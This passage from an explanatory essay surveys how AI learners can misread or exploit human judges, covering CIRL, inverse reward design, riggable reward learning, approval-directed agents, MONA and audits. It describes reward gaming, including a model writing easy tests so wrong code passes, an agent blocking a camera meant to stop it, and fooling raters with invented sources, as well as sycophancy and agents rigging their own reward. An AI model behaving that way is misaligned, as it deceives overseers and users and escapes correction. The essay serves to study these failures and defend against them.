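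The best-known evidential design is the two-player game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and a robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in an optimal pair of strategies using only the current state of the world and its belief about θ.

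In one of the paper's examples, θ is how much the human values a paperclip, and 1 − θ is how much she values a staple. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 of immediate value, but the robot infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

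The robot would gain nothing by tricking her into making two paperclips, since that would not change θ. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes this approach as removing the incentive to game oversight, whereas other methods are meant to strengthen the oversight.

The game assumes that the human knows θ, that θ stays fixed, and that the robot has a correct model of how her actions depend on it. The rater who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no θ to communicate. Even when people have clear preferences, a robot that misreads their behaviour will pursue the wrong θ and have no evidence of its mistake.

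People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She forgets about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through any lava it meets.

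Their method assumes that Alice was likely to write a reward that led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Where there is no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so her choice between them is no evidence of what she thinks about lava. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, and if it also plans cautiously, it goes around it. In simulated tests, these robots avoided lava that a robot taking the reward literally crossed.

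By this reasoning, if raters never looked up a source, their approvals are poor evidence about answers that depend on whether a source exists. But the method relies on Alice being mostly right within her training environment. If raters were already approving invented sources during training, a learner built on that assumption would make the same mistake.

### When the learner has the wrong idea of the judge

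A learner that treats approval as evidence needs a model of the judge's errors, and training can make a good model out of date. In the earlier example, raters at first approved 20 per cent of the wrong answers. Out of every 100 answers, they approved 54 correct and 8 wrong, so an approved answer had an 87 per cent chance of being correct.

After the persuasive model raised the share of wrong answers that the judges approved from 20 to 64 per cent, they approved about 26 wrong answers along with the same 54 correct ones. The chance that an approved answer was correct fell to 68 per cent, but a learner that still assumes the old error rates will keep inferring 87 per cent.

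The learner may even become more confident that approved answers are correct as the model gets better at fooling the raters. The approval rate has risen from 62 to nearly 80 per cent. If the learner treats the raters' approval rate for wrong answers as fixed at 20 per cent, it can explain the rise only by estimating that the model now gets 85 per cent of answers right. It would then put the chance that an approved answer is correct at 96 per cent.

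If the learner had an accurate model of the judge's errors, it would gain nothing by persuading the judge, because it would give approval less weight as approval became less informative. But somebody would have to keep the error rates up to date. Each rate also has to be for a specific kind of judgment, which is one reason to follow Coyne's advice and collect separate labels for accuracy and tone.

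A learning method can also be based on a wrong assumption about which question raters were answering. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment in which people compared short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, so people preferred clips in which the character got closer to the top. The learning method was based on the assumption that they were judging only what happened in each clip, so it gave the top of the ladder a reward of its own, and the trained player climbed up and stopped there.

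Even a small mistake of this kind can make the agent do much worse. In a simplified version of Van Roy's example, a trip takes about 100 steps, with a reward of −1 at an intermediate stop and 20 on arrival. An agent that keeps repeating the trip averages about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward at the stop is +1 instead of −1, the agent maximizes it by staying at the stop forever, where its true reward is −1 per step. Van Roy and a colleague have proposed a different model of people's choices, in which the chooser also considers how promising the position is at the end of the clip.

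Raters sometimes misjudge the learner's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater choosing between two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a long, safe one. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly, so a rater who overestimates the car may prefer it, and the trained car may drive off the cliff. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

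They also proved that, in a simple case where the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss can be ten times the mistake. A learner could in principle correct for this, but only with information about what the raters believed about the agent as well as what they preferred.

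### Choosing which evidence to collect

A learner that interprets every verdict correctly may still be able to choose which verdicts it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1, but each reward counts only if that career is the right one for the child, and the child accepts whatever the first parent says. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

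Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's actions affect which reward function it should expect to end up with. In an uninfluenceable process, facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, and the agent can only discover them. If the parents agree, for instance, it makes no difference which of them the child asks. This is the *Euthyphro* distinction applied to goals, because a riggable learner creates the answer by asking instead of discovering one that already exists.

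An unriggable process falls between these. The agent cannot change the average result but may still manipulate individual ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets a reward if its side loses instead. Each reward function still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

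The researchers tested the career example on a small grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent's learning rule weighted the two careers equally until it asked somebody, so it avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money. The agent calculated that this was worth 4.9, but under the correct reward function it was worth −0.1. Going directly to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

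Their remedy is to make the agent learn from what would have happened without its interference. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. Forging the note doesn't help if the agent must instead maximise the reward that the person would have written had we never switched the agent on. In the grid, the corrected agent used the answer the mother would have given under a fixed plan and went straight to the right square.

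In the experiments, the mother's answer was correct by assumption. The remedy stops an agent from choosing its judge, but it does not help if the judge would have been wrong anyway. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. To use the remedy, developers would therefore have to give up some of their freedom to correct a system when they notice a mistake, or settle a great deal in advance.

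### Letting approval define the goal

Some researchers have gone in the opposite direction. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the report about the diamond in the vault, proposed "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest estimate, rather than inferring a goal and planning how to achieve it.

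The main attraction of an approval-directed agent is that nobody has to get the goal right beforehand. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction, because correction would interfere with that goal. An approval-directed agent would accept correction as long as its overseer would disapprove of its resisting. A mistake also affects only one action at a time, and the overseer can change her mind before the next one.

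In this design, the overseer's considered verdict defines the best action, but the training labels are only evidence of that verdict. The people who gave them may have had three minutes to decide, so the labels can differ from what the same people would say after thinking at length. The panel that chose a flattering tone for a chatbot had the same problem.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a related method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for everything that follows from it, including a verdict the step helped to corrupt. MONA instead rewards each step according to how promising an overseer thinks it looks as part of a plan, and gives no extra credit if the plan later scores well.

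In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, because its later code could pass them even if it was wrong. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the model did not learn to do this. In another experiment, an agent on a grid could push boxes into a hole, but a camera was supposed to stop it after one box. The agent learned to block the camera with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

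A drawback of MONA is that the model may never learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the point of its early steps. A chess player trained this way could learn to sacrifice its queen only if the overseer could already see why the sacrifice might work. MONA also doesn't stop a model from learning to win approval with a wrong answer in a single step, as when a chatbot invents a source to convince a rater.

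The DeepMind researchers could show that MONA helped because they knew whether the code was right and whether the agent had blocked the camera. Even a method that lets approval define the training reward needs a measurement other than approval to show that it works.

### Telling the model about its judge

A developer who knows how a judge errs can also describe the errors to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they described a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping the model would behave as that evaluator would want.

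Harris and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on politically slanted articles, each with a label such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative", and then asked it to write for an "unbiased" evaluator. Another language model judged 64.8 per cent of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels and 49.4 per cent after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0 per cent, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop seen without them. The judge belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

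In their second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. It earned a reward of 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and s for wrongly accepting one, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model saw a label describing it. At the end, the researchers set the label to zero.

| | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
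|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the model accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The runs varied widely around these averages. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to follow the labels, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

The second test was also easier than the problem developers face. Whenever s was below 1, the model received more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so it had already encountered evaluators who rewarded honesty. A harder test would use only evaluators who rewarded the same error, then check whether the model behaved differently when an evaluator was described as infallible.

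The method depends on accurate descriptions of the evaluators. Harris and colleagues knew how suggestible each evaluator was because they had set the level themselves. A developer who doesn't know that her raters never look up sources can't include that fact in the label. Even with good labels, the model might become an evaluation simulator for a stricter-sounding judge, and learn what such a judge would accept without learning to report what is true.

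### Keeping a check independent

All these approaches work better if someone keeps measuring how the judge errs. The simplest way is an independent audit, in which people check a random sample of approved answers by other means, such as looking up every source. In the example above, they should find about 13 wrong answers in every 100 approved from the original model and about 32 in every 100 from the persuasive one. The audit works only if the facts can be found and the sample includes the cases that matter. A random sample could easily have missed the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so auditors also need to sample small groups separately.

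If the developer starts rewarding the model for passing the audit, the effect depends on how good the audit is. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, their models became more accurate and fooled people less. But if the auditors check only that each source exists, and not that it supports the claim, the model can learn to cite real sources for false claims, and its audit results will improve.

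A developer can also train on an audit without meaning to, if she audits many models and releases the one with the fewest errors. That model may have been lucky, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, and auditing new answers from it would correct for that. But if she keeps choosing models this way, she will also favour any that exploit the auditors' blind spots.

Delayed review means judging an answer later, when consequences that a rater could not see at first may have appeared. A program that looked fine after ten minutes may crash a month later, and a user who enjoyed a flattering answer may regret following it. Some consequences take years to appear, as they did for buyers who relied on the ratings of mortgage securities. Delayed review works only if the consequences do appear, someone can trace them to the answer, and the harm in the meantime is tolerable.

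Rewarding a model for a favorable delayed review creates the problem MONA was meant to avoid, because the model then gets credit for any earlier step that influences the reviewer. A developer could instead use the reviews only to update her estimate of how often raters approve wrong answers, but she would learn of a new trick only after it had misled some users.

A third option is a stronger judge that the developer keeps out of training, such as an expert with more time or a more capable AI model. This judge helps most if its errors differ from the raters'. In the earlier example, 40 of the persuasive model's 100 answers were wrong, 25 of them because they relied on invented sources, and raters approved about 26 of the 40. If the stronger judge missed one in ten wrong answers of every kind, it would approve only two or three of those 26. If it reasoned very well but, like the raters, never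 looked up a source, it could approve all 22 or 23 of them that cited an invented one. A less capable judge with access to a library catalogue would catch more.

Once the developer trains on the stronger judge's verdicts, training also rewards exploiting that judge's blind spots, so she needs another judge that doesn't share them. She may not find many such judges. Kohli's nine language models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.
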